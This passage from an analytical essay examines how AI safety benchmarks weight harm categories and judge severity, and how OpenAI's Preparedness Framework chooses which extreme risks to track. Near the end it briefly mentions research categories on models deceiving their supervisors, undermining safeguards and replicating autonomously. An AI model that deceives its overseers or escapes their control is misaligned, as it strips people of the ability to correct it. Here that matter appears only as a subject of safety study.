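where p is how often people make requests of that kind, s is how much harm a failure does on average, and v is the violation rate. A category's weight should therefore be proportional to p times s. Equal weights are right if common failures are mild and rare ones are severe, to just the degree that the two cancel out. This is at least more plausible than the idea that defamation and child sexual exploitation are equally bad. But it would be a lucky coincidence if it held across 12 categories, and MLCommons does not argue that it does.

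Weighting harms only by how common the requests are also gives strange results. In the collection of real conversations that Yu and colleagues used to adjust failure rates, sexual content made up 5.93% and self-harm 0.05%. If a benchmark used these figures as weights, sexual content would count nearly 120 times as much as self-harm. Such weights are fine for estimating how often failures occur, which is how Yu and colleagues use them. As a measure of harm, they would imply that encouraging someone to cut themselves is no worse than writing a sex scene. Yu and colleagues recommend adding severity, which raises the question of who should judge it.

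### Four ways to report the same answers

Pooling is only one way to combine results. Here are four ways to report models A and B from the worked example, which has 900 prompts on illegal activity and 100 on celebrities.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Looks safer | When the rule makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 1.8% | 3.8% | A | The prompt counts match how much each category matters |
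| Equal average of category rates | 5% | 3% | B | A percentage point is equally bad in every category |
| Worst category | 9% | 4% | B | One bad category makes a system unsafe, and the same rate is equally bad in each |
| No overall score | 1% and 9% | 4% and 2% | The reader decides | Readers know how much each category matters to them |

An equal average would have solved the problem with hate in v0.5 by giving each category one seventh of the weight, however many group names the templates inserted. In AILuminate, the pooled rate and the equal average are the same because each category has the same number of items.

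Scoring a model by its worst category fits how people think about some kinds of safety. Excellent brakes don't make up for a car's missing seat belts. But someone still has to compare the harms to decide which category is worst. Model A's worst failure rate is 9%, on celebrity stories, and Model B's is 4%, on illegal activity, so B looks safer. If a failure on illegal activity counts more than 2.25 times as much as one on celebrity stories, B's result becomes worse than A's, and A looks safer.

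The worst category is also a noisy measure, and it gets noisier as a test covers more harms. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 1% in every category, and each category has 1,000 prompts. Chance alone will push at least one category to 1.5% or higher about 45% of the time with seven categories, and nearly two-thirds of the time with 12. If the reference rate were also 1%, that would drop the system from "Good" to "Fair" on AILuminate's scale. Broader tests would therefore make systems look worse, which discourages good coverage. A team could correct for this by writing more prompts per category or by allowing for the margin of error.

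Leaving out the overall score avoids these problems but leaves readers to weight the categories themselves. Ghosh and colleagues publish separate grades for each category partly because different uses of a system carry different hazards. A bank and a children's homework site have good reason to weigh the same 12 grades differently. But a reader without firm views may just count how many grades are "Good" or better, which again weights every category equally.

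### What a weight can't say

When scores are added up, a weight sets how much progress on one harm makes up for failures on another, which is different from how important each harm is. Someone who says that child sexual exploitation matters more than defamation may mean that no amount of progress on defamation could make up for failures on child sexual exploitation. No weights in a sum can express that unless defamation counts for nothing. Even with a weight of 100 to 1, enough progress on defamation still makes up for some failures on child sexual exploitation.

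Economists also combine measures with a geometric average, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so that a very low score is harder to offset. This works well for countries, whose scores vary widely, but it barely changes the result for safety tests in which most systems pass most prompts. Model A gives safe answers 99% of the time on one test and 91% on the other. The ordinary average of these scores is 95.0%, and the geometric average is 94.9%.

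Another method compares systems category by category and ignores the margins. A does better on illegal activity and B does better on celebrities, so A looks safer once illegal activity has more than half of the weight, instead of 70%. Here a weight does mean importance, and the handbook recommends methods of this kind when a gain on one goal should not make up for a loss on another. The drawback is that a system that fails on 50% of the celebrity prompts is rated no worse than one that fails on 3%, as long as both do worse than the system they are compared with.

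Weights can also mislead when categories are correlated. Paruolo and colleagues return to the university dean, who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work when rating her staff. This time all three scores vary by the same amount, but teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7. The paper measures each score's importance by its squared correlation with the final rating, which is 0.66 for teaching and for administration but only 0.23 for publications. By this measure, publications count for about a third as much as teaching, even though the dean weighted them equally.

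Something similar probably happens in safety benchmarks. Developers train models to refuse many kinds of criminal request, so a model that reliably refuses to help with violent crimes is likely to refuse to help with theft and weapons too. If false stories about real people depend more on a model's factual accuracy, defamation scores will not rise and fall with the others. Defamation could then have less influence on which system ranks highest than its one-twelfth weight suggests.

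Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the weights hardly ever matched the measures' actual importance. In most cases, because of correlations between the measures, no set of positive weights could produce the importance that the indices' makers had stated. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) set out an algebraic method for making each measure account for a chosen share of the variation in the total, once the measures are on a common scale.

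Using this method to give every category equal influence could suit a league table, but it is a poor way to decide whether a system is safe. It stretches small differences between systems and shrinks large ones. If systems' scores ranged from 0.1% to 0.2% on weapons and from 5% to 50% on defamation, the two gaps would count about the same, so one percentage point on weapons would count as much as about 450 on defamation. That ratio might be right, but it would come from the spread of the scores, without anyone having considered how bad either harm is.

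## How severity is judged, and by whom

Weighting harms by severity requires someone to judge how severe each one is, but most benchmark makers don't record such a judgement. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Fourteen of those justified the levels, for example by citing earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. The rest relied on their makers' opinions or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

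### Four working scales

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) sorts harmful answers into three levels for a dataset that developers can use to train safer models. Minor harm is brief, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law, and it can be severe for individuals or limited for groups, so professionals or the government have to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources. The team drew most heavily on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the AI company Anthropic wrote to address extreme risks from its models, but also on sources such as age ratings for films and video games and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. These sources grade different things. Age ratings, for example, measure how unsuitable a film or game is, while an emergency agency judges how much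 help a disaster requires.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), by three Microsoft researchers, uses four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. To see whether models' answers were more or less harmful than the prompts, annotators rated 1,250 prompts and the answers to them separately, giving each text a level for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The levels merge adjacent pairs from Microsoft's public scale of 0 to 7, so a text at level 1 on that scale counts as safe.

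OpenAI's scale also has four levels, from negligible to high, but it measures risk, combining severity with likelihood. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* to evaluate a way of training models to give safe partial help where they would once have refused. A language model graded the answers. The summary definitions of the lowest and highest levels overlap, because harm is negligible if its likelihood is extremely low and high if the worst case is severe. An answer with a tiny chance of helping someone start an epidemic fits both. The grader's instructions don't resolve the overlap, because they name the four levels without defining them.

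The scale still shows differences among unsafe answers that a pass/fail rate would hide. On prompts about dangerous biology, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderate or high, compared with 42.7% for the older model o3. But a reader can't tell from these figures whether the possible harms became milder or only less likely.

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pairs images with text, used the finest scale. GPT-4o scored each request from 0 to 10 by how bad the consequences would be. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 mean irreversible harm that isn't fatal, and 7 to 10 mean death or disaster. A serious harm that people recover from, such as a badly broken leg, doesn't fit neatly into any of these bands.

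The four scales would treat the same two answers quite differently. Suppose one answer helps somebody commit a murder, and another is a hoax that gives millions of people the wrong election date. On a plain reading of the published definitions, they would land roughly here:

| Scale | Help with one murder | Election hoax |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Moderate, because the victim is an individual | Severe, if it takes a national effort to put right |
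| Hu and colleagues | Probably high, under violence | Safe, because it fits none of the four categories |
| Yuan and colleagues | High, because the worst case is severe | Depends on how many people would believe it |
| Shi and colleagues | 7 or more, because somebody dies | Probably 4 to 6, because nobody dies but the vote can't easily be rerun |

Ji and colleagues would rank the hoax above the murder, and Shi and colleagues would do the reverse. Both orders are defensible, but each depends on a choice about whether scale or death matters more.

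### What an average assumes

The levels on these scales are ordinal, meaning they give only an order, like finishing places in a race. The winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. A ratio scale, such as weight or money, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice another.

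Averaging ordinal severity levels treats the distances between them as known. Suppose Models C and D each give ten harmful answers, scored 1 for minor, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. All of C's answers are moderate, so its average is 2. Six of D's are minor and four are severe, so its average is 1.8 and D looks safer. If the team had scored severe answers as 10, the order of the levels would be the same, but D's average would be 4.6 and C would look much safer. C looks safer whenever a severe answer scores more than 3.5. The labels "minor", "moderate" and "severe" give only the order of the levels, so they can't be used to determine whether a severe answer should score that much.

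Shi and colleagues build this assumption into their overall score:

Overall = ⅓ × (relevance rate + (1 − harmful rate × average severity) + refusal rate)

Average severity here covers only the harmful answers and runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying it by the harmful rate gives the average over all answers, with harmless ones counted as zero. One answer scored 10 therefore adds as much to this average as two scored 5. GPT-4o gave a score of 10 to a request for help developing a nuclear weapon, and a 3 to a request for improper ways to make easy money in a bar. If the answers got the same scores as the requests, three answers to the first request would count as much as ten to the second.

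The researchers checked GPT-4o against 35 human annotators. It agreed with them on about 94% of the severity levels for requests. For the severity of answers, they turned GPT-4o's scores into rankings, compared pairs, and found 92% agreement. This is good evidence that GPT-4o puts answers in roughly the order people would. But the overall score also depends on a 10 being twice as bad as a 5, which agreement on rankings doesn't show.

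One way to avoid the problem is to report how many answers fall at each level, as Yuan and colleagues do for their harm scale. They average a different set of ratings, in which people scored answers from 0 for unsafe to 3 for safe, but they also publish the full distribution. Severity also affects the reward their method gives a model in training, which is an answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each between 0 and 1. Milder violations get partial safety scores, and whoever sets those scores decides how far helpfulness can offset harm. For example, a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 earns as much as a perfectly safe one that is half as helpful.

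Another way is to ask experts how far apart the levels are. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues used experts' judgements to convert the four levels of a clinical scale, 0 to 3, to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One case at the top level then counts as much as ten at level 1, rather than three as it would with equal steps. Other experts might choose different numbers, but readers can see these and argue about them.

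A third way is to let people pick their own numbers. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked Facebook users how much they would fine someone for posting various kinds of content, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They averaged the two amounts to get a severity score. They also asked how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale, and Americans rated images of child exploitation only 1.88 times as high as clickbait. In the money-based scores, the ratio was almost 15.

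The researchers conclude that the five-point scale hides how severe the worst content is. That is probably right, but neither ratio means much. If "not at all upsetting" had scored 0 instead of 1, the ratio of 1.88 would have been about 2.5. The money figures have a similar problem. To make answers comparable across people and currencies, the researchers rescaled each person's amounts so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. Fines from $900 to $1,000 and fines from $0 to $1,000 therefore end up with the same range. Rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's answers but not the ratios between those answers, so the result is at best an interval scale. The two methods also measure different things, since people can find something very upsetting without wanting to fine anyone for it.

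In all eight countries, the money-based scores rose faster and faster towards the top of the ranking, so the step between the two worst kinds of content was much larger than the step between the two mildest. If these scores reflect what people think, scales with equal steps give the worst harms too little weight.

### A tax dodge, a drug lab and a false arrest

Even with a perfect scale, someone would have to decide what makes one harm worse than another. Harms differ in whether they kill or injure, how many people they affect, whether they are reversible, how vulnerable the victims are, whether the victims consented, and whether the damage is concentrated or spread thinly.

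The earlier comparison between illegal activity and celebrity falsehoods depends heavily on which of these the team stresses. For example, a chatbot might help a man illegally avoid $5,000 of tax, explain how to make methamphetamine in a kitchen, or make up a news story about an actor being arrested for assault.

| What the team stresses | Worst of the three | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Drug lab | Fires, fumes and overdoses can kill |
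| Number seriously harmed | Drug lab | It may supply dozens of people, while the story mainly harms one |
| Reversibility | Drug lab, then the story | The tax office can still collect the money, but a correction won't reach every reader |
| Vulnerability | Drug lab | Many buyers are addicted, while a famous actor can hire lawyers |
| Consent | False story | Buyers chose to take the drug, but the actor agreed to nothing |
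| Small losses to many people | Tax dodge | Every other taxpayer pays a little more |

"Illegal activity" therefore has no fixed place above or below celebrity falsehoods, because on most counts the drug lab is worse than the false story and the tax dodge is milder. If the actor were 14 or had recently attempted suicide, however, the false story could rank worst of the three on vulnerability and might lead to a death.

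The same answer can be rated less safe when the user is more vulnerable. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots general questions about health and money. A language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a user profile written by someone who had worked in healthcare or financial advice. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, chronic illness and little support, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6.

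The researchers didn't check the ratings against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. It is believable that ratings would fall, because advice to cut back on spending means something different to a person who is already skipping meals. A benchmark without user profiles in effect rates every answer as if the user were roughly average in vulnerability.

Consent is hard to use in judging severity because a rater who sees only one question and one answer usually can't tell whether the user has really consented. Many people think that adults may take risks with their own health, which would make an answer about extreme fasting less serious than one about poisoning a neighbour. But consent depends on knowing the risk, so a user who is told by a chatbot that a three-week fast is harmless hasn't agreed to the danger. Addiction also weakens consent, and so does being a child.

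Raters who judge answers one at a time can easily miss harm that is spread across many people. If one chatbot user's trick costs 100 million taxpayers a total of $5,000, each loses a two-hundredth of a cent, and any sensible rater would call the harm minor. But if a million users did the same, the total loss would be $5 billion, or $50 per taxpayer.

Philosophers disagree about whether small losses can add up to something worse than one great loss. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's losses would have to say that Jones should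 wait if there are enough viewers. Summing severity scores in a benchmark follows the utilitarian approach, since enough mild failures will always outweigh a terrible one. Grading a system by its worst category is closer to Scanlon's view.

### What raters agree on

If experts and philosophers disagree, benchmark makers might ask the public. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and one about trafficking children across borders marked the top.

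The researchers wanted prompts that people would disagree about, so they had a language model write 11 versions of each of the 5,692 prompts in AIR-Bench 2024, from harmless to clearly harmful. They chose 150 of these versions, nearly two thirds from the middle three levels of harmfulness. One asks which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm, a question that could come from a nurse or from someone in danger.

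People rated prompts as more harmful when they involved harm to children, self-harm or crime, and less harmful when they involved psychological or social harm. A prompt's topic explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' measured traits, such as age, education, politics and moral values, explained 2%. Including interactions between traits raised the share explained by traits to 7%. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to rate them as less harmful.

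The researchers chose prompts that ranged from innocent to terrible, which guaranteed that the prompts would explain a good deal of the variation in ratings, so that result doesn't show that people mostly agree. Most of the variation had nothing to do with the traits they measured, and two people of the same age, education and politics can still disagree sharply. Some of that disagreement is consistent enough to predict. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's ratings, its predictions for the other 50 prompts were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings.

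*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* also reports a cross-country experiment in which some features of a social media post's content strongly affected how hateful people found it, while its context had little effect.

Differences between countries are larger. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 1,696 people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person judged a random half of 66 kinds of content. People in all eight countries ranked spam and clickbait among the least severe. Content that harms children and other vulnerable groups had the worst median rank overall. In every country, most of the six worst-ranked kinds involved large-scale harm, such as terrorism.

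Countries differed much more over the middle of the list. They disagreed most about posts selling marijuana, which ranked high in Vietnam and Indonesia and low in Brazil and the United States. False news also ranked higher in Vietnam and Indonesia than elsewhere. Violent content had a median rank of 23 out of 66 in the United States and 46 in the Philippines. For 18 of the 66 kinds, at least two countries were 33 or more places apart.

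The researchers stress this disagreement and argue that platforms shouldn't apply one set of rules worldwide. But their figures also show considerable agreement. The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). Some of the big gaps are probably noise, since only about 100 people per country rated each kind of content, and comparing the highest and lowest of eight uncertain ranks exaggerates the difference.

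A benchmark maker could conclude from this that weighting spam and child exploitation equally would be hard to defend anywhere, but that the right weight for drug sales depends on whom you ask. However, such surveys measure how severe people think a harm is, and people can overlook damage they rarely see. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues warn against neglecting the content at the bottom of their list, such as sales of prescription drugs.

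The wording of the question also affects severity ratings. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers had 637 people rate AI-generated images from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found an image themselves and once for how harmful others would find it. All groups gave higher ratings for others, but by different amounts. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, and Black raters 1.09 and 1.23. Women gave higher ratings than men on both questions. That gap barely changed when the researchers left out the 350 images that showed women in sexual or stereotyped ways, so those images don't explain it. A team that asks only "is this harmful?" doesn't know which of the two questions its raters are answering.

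The raters also left 5,372 comments, which show some of their reasons. When an image contained nudity, raters often seemed less concerned about stereotypes or violence in it, perhaps because nudity is easier to spot. Distorted faces disturbed people even when nothing harmful was going on. The comments are a less reliable guide to what raters in general thought, because a third of the raters wrote none and 90 commented on more than 20 images each.

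Most benchmark makers settle disagreements before anyone outside sees them. At Microsoft, two annotators independently labelled 571 of the 1,250 records. They discussed the cases they disagreed on with two more reviewers until they reached a consensus, and one of the original annotators then labelled the rest using the resulting guidance. This makes the labels more consistent, but more than half of them come from one person, and readers can't see which cases were disputed.

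### Tumours, belt buckles and false alarms

Testers might hope to avoid these disputes by measuring how systems behave and leaving the value judgements to others. Philosophers of science have debated a similar position, the value-free ideal, since the mid-twentieth century. It holds that scientists' moral and political values may influence which questions they study, but should not affect what they conclude from the evidence.

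Richard Rudner attacked the ideal in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner thought we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong about such a claim inductive risk.

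The argument applies to the size of a safety test. If a system answers 300 prompts without a violation, a tester can be about 95% confident that its true violation rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a violation. A team might accept the first result for false celebrity stories but require the second for nerve gas. To choose the number of prompts sensibly, the team needs some view of how much worse it would be to miss a problem with nerve gas.

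Richard Jeffrey defended a version of the ideal in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He denied the first step, arguing that scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave acting on it to others. People use the same finding for many purposes, so no single standard of "strong enough" could suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that being 90% confident of a hypothesis is different from accepting a further hypothesis about one's confidence.

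Jeffrey's advice is good for the final grade. A benchmark maker that calls systems "Excellent" or "Poor" could publish the violation rate in each category, with a margin of error, so that readers could apply their own standards.

But values also enter earlier, as Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her cases is a study of whether dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks a false alarm, and calling it benign risks missing a danger. The pathologists had to make that choice before anyone could calculate a probability.

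Hu and colleagues tested two language models as graders of chatbot answers by comparing their flags with human labels. GPT-5 caught 48% of the harmful labels, but only 23% of its flags were correct. DeepSeek V3.1 caught fewer, 32%, but 39% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 is the better choice if missing a harmful answer is much worse than a false alarm, and DeepSeek is better if false alarms would make the results useless. A team's choice of grader therefore affects every violation rate it publishes.

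A follower of Jeffrey could say that graders should report probabilities too. Li and colleagues found some support for this when they tested WildGuard, a model built to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Its yes-or-no verdicts were on average 40 points away from people's ratings, slightly worse than random numbers, while its probabilities were 36 points away. Publishing the probabilities would let readers set their own threshold. But somebody still has to define "harmful" for the grader and decide, for example, whether insulting a dead actor counts.

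The choice of categories fits least well with Jeffrey's division of labour, because readers can apply their own values only to rates that somebody has measured. Defenders of the value-free ideal can accept that values guide this choice, since it is a choice of what to study. They can add that a 2% violation rate for defamation is a fact whatever the tester's reasons for measuring it, but that is true only of each rate taken alone.

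## How AI companies decide which extreme risks to test for

Several companies that build the most capable AI models test them for extreme risks, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic. They publish the rules for these tests in frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" means the most advanced models). In a framework, a company names the categories of risk it will test for and sets capability thresholds in each one. A threshold describes what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. The company also commits to responding when a model crosses a threshold, for example by adding safeguards or delaying the release.

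### A threshold in place of a score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. For weapons, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment.

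OpenAI must not release a model that has reached the High capability threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical threshold, it also needs such safeguards during development, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out what they should be.

OpenAI uses these tests to estimate how much a model could help a determined attacker, so it runs them on versions of the model that almost never refuse. A benchmark such as AILuminate instead measures how often a model gives harmful answers. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews OpenAI's test results and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's top leadership decides.

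Companies don't add up results across categories, so a safe result on cyberattacks can't offset a dangerous one on weapons, and a single category can delay a release. A harm outside the tracked categories can't trigger any of these duties, however badly the model does on it. The choice of categories therefore matters even more here than in a benchmark, where each category is only part of the total score.

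### How bad is "severe"?

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the threshold this high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

There is a good case for keeping the list short, because a team that also had to deal with spam would have less time for epidemics. But a cutoff doesn't make attention proportional to severity. A harm just below the cutoff gets no attention under the framework, and a harm that would kill a few thousand people meets the "severe" criterion just as one that would kill millions does.

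Since either kind of damage is enough to meet the definition, it also implies a dollar value for each death. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, one death counts as much as $100 million of damage. A grave injury counts as much as a death. Damage to institutions, such as a rigged election, counts only if it also kills or injures people or costs money.

### Four harms and five criteria

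To become a tracked category, a capability has to create a risk that meets all five of OpenAI's criteria:

- **Plausible:** It is possible to describe a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** At least one plausible scenario would reach the bar for severe harm.
- **Net new:** People could not have brought about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators.
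- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI doesn't give its verdict on each criterion for the harms it left out. Applying the definitions to four harms gives roughly these results:

| Criterion | Biological attack | Mass persuasion | Slow erosion of trust | False celebrity story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
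| Measurable | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Severe | Yes | Probably not | Possibly | No |
| Net new | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Arguable | Probably not | Yes |

A biological attack easily meets the criteria. A model might coach someone with a little laboratory training through making and releasing a known pathogen. OpenAI tests how much a model helps at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release. A disease that spreads easily and kills many of those infected could cause millions of deaths, and nobody can undo its release. The High threshold includes the "net new" criterion, since it counts only help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

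In a case of mass persuasion, a model could talk privately with millions of voters and swing a national election. This harm is net new, because nobody could afford a personal conversation with every voter in 2021. Researchers can measure whether a chat changes a volunteer's mind, but it is much harder to tell whether a million chats would change an election. Whether the harm meets the speed criterion is debatable, since voters can change their minds later but countries rarely rerun elections. The severity criterion is the most likely to exclude it, because a stolen election need not kill anyone and the loss of self-government can't be measured in dollars. The winner might start a war, but that harm would also depend on many other people's decisions.

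Slow erosion of trust might do better on severity. Suppose large numbers of fake articles and videos lead people, over ten years, to stop believing newspapers, courts and doctors. If many of them then refused vaccines, thousands could die. But this harm fails the measurability criterion, because no pre-release test of a model can track what a society will believe a decade later. It probably also fails the last criterion, because society would have years to respond.

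By contrast, the false story about an actor's arrest is easy to measure (AILuminate has 1,000 prompts on defamation), and the actor feels the harm at once. But it fails on severity, and it fails on plausibility because there is no believable path from one ruined career to thousands of deaths. It also isn't net new, since gossip writers could make up arrests long before 2021.

### What the other four criteria do

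Only one of the five criteria is about how bad a harm is. The others ask whether there is a path to the harm, whether it can be tested for, whether anything about it is new, and whether there would be time to fix it. A company can therefore leave out a harm that is worse than one it tracks.

OpenAI, for example, tracked nuclear weapons in 2023 but moved them in 2025 to a list of "research categories", which it studies but does not yet treat as tracked risks. It explains that building a nuclear weapon takes materials and equipment that are very hard to get, and that it can't fully study the subject without access to classified information. The scarcity of materials and equipment makes the harm less likely, but the lack of classified information only makes it harder to test for. As with poison gas in the benchmarks, a catastrophic harm is effectively ranked lower because it is hard to test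 for, though OpenAI at least explains the move and still plans research.

The criterion about speed is easier to defend. If a harm builds up slowly and people can undo it, a company can release a model, watch what happens and correct its mistakes, which it can't do with an epidemic. But this assumes that somebody notices the harm. If a chatbot had 300 million users and its bad medical advice killed one in 100,000 of them over several years, 3,000 people would die, enough to count as "thousands". The deaths would be scattered among ordinary deaths, and the company might take years to find the cause. OpenAI could say that it would fix the model after the first few cases, but it would have to recognise them first.

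Whether a harm meets the criteria also depends on how someone describes it. One false story about an actor isn't net new, but a million different false stories for $100 would be, because the definition counts a lower cost as new. Persuasion looks severe if it means a machine that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, but mild if it means cheap opinion articles.

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement even though faster AI research doesn't injure anyone by itself. Its reason is that self-improvement could bring new dangers faster than the company can find and control them, with consequences that are hard to predict. Mass persuasion could also lead to severe harm indirectly, for example by helping to elect a bad government that starts a war. There may still be good reasons to treat the two risks differently, for instance if losing control of an AI system is harder to reverse than losing an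 election. But the five criteria don't settle this, and OpenAI doesn't compare the two in its published reasons.

### Persuasion in 2023

Persuasion had been one of four tracked categories in the first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) published in December of that year. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI described the list as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Each category had four levels. For persuasion, they were:

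| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | It would be like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Persuade about as well as someone who can change a whole country | It could dramatically affect elections |
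| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling nations |

OpenAI applied the same rules to all four categories. It could release a model only if the model scored Medium or lower in each category once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower. These rules would have barred the release of a model as persuasive as a national leader, and also of one that let people with introductory training make biological weapons. By giving both capabilities the same level, OpenAI ranked them as equally serious for decisions about release.

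### Why OpenAI dropped it, and what critics said

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, which had previously given it equal standing with biological weapons. It explained that it already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigated misuse. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from. It also said that persuasion risks didn't fit the framework's criteria, which centre on its definition of severe harm, but didn't say which criterion they failed.

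OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the company would instead handle persuasion risks through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations into misuse, including influence operations. Apart from the Model Spec, these mostly work after release, and a ban on campaigning doesn't measure how persuasive a model is beforehand.

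*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes reactions from experts. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. This is an objection to the high bar for severity, because harm to vulnerable people can be terrible for each of them without adding up to thousands of deaths. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk less priority just as their systems were getting closer to it. Under the 2023 rules, a High score for persuasion would have blocked a release, so OpenAI removed a possible obstacle to its own products, whatever its motive.

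An AI safety researcher who worked elsewhere, and who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, defended OpenAI. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because it is hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than weapons or cyberattacks. His argument has some merit. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, so a model that scores high on persuasion might do a lot of good. But OpenAI does track skill at finding security flaws, which is just as ambiguous because defenders need it too.

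In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion. But the old Critical level covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and thezvi argues that no law or labelling standard would protect people from such a model. The post also argues that the purpose of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

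This seems right, and OpenAI's own rules make its position harder to defend. It created the research categories for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, and it put nuclear weapons and autonomous replication there. It could have added persuasion, even if persuasion was impossible to measure well. To leave it off both lists, OpenAI had to believe either that even extreme persuasion couldn't contribute to severe harm, which contradicts what it wrote in 2023, or that rules on use and monitoring would be enough. The second belief is reasonable for cheap propaganda but much less so for persuasion at the old Critical level.

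In 2023 the old category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away secrets or access), and both topics remain in version 2. Deception is now in the research category on undermining safeguards, and social engineering is in the one on long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore still studies whether a model can fool the people supervising it or trick someone during a cyberattack. The framework no longer covers a model's ability to change how people vote.

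### Manipulation returns in a second document

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference.

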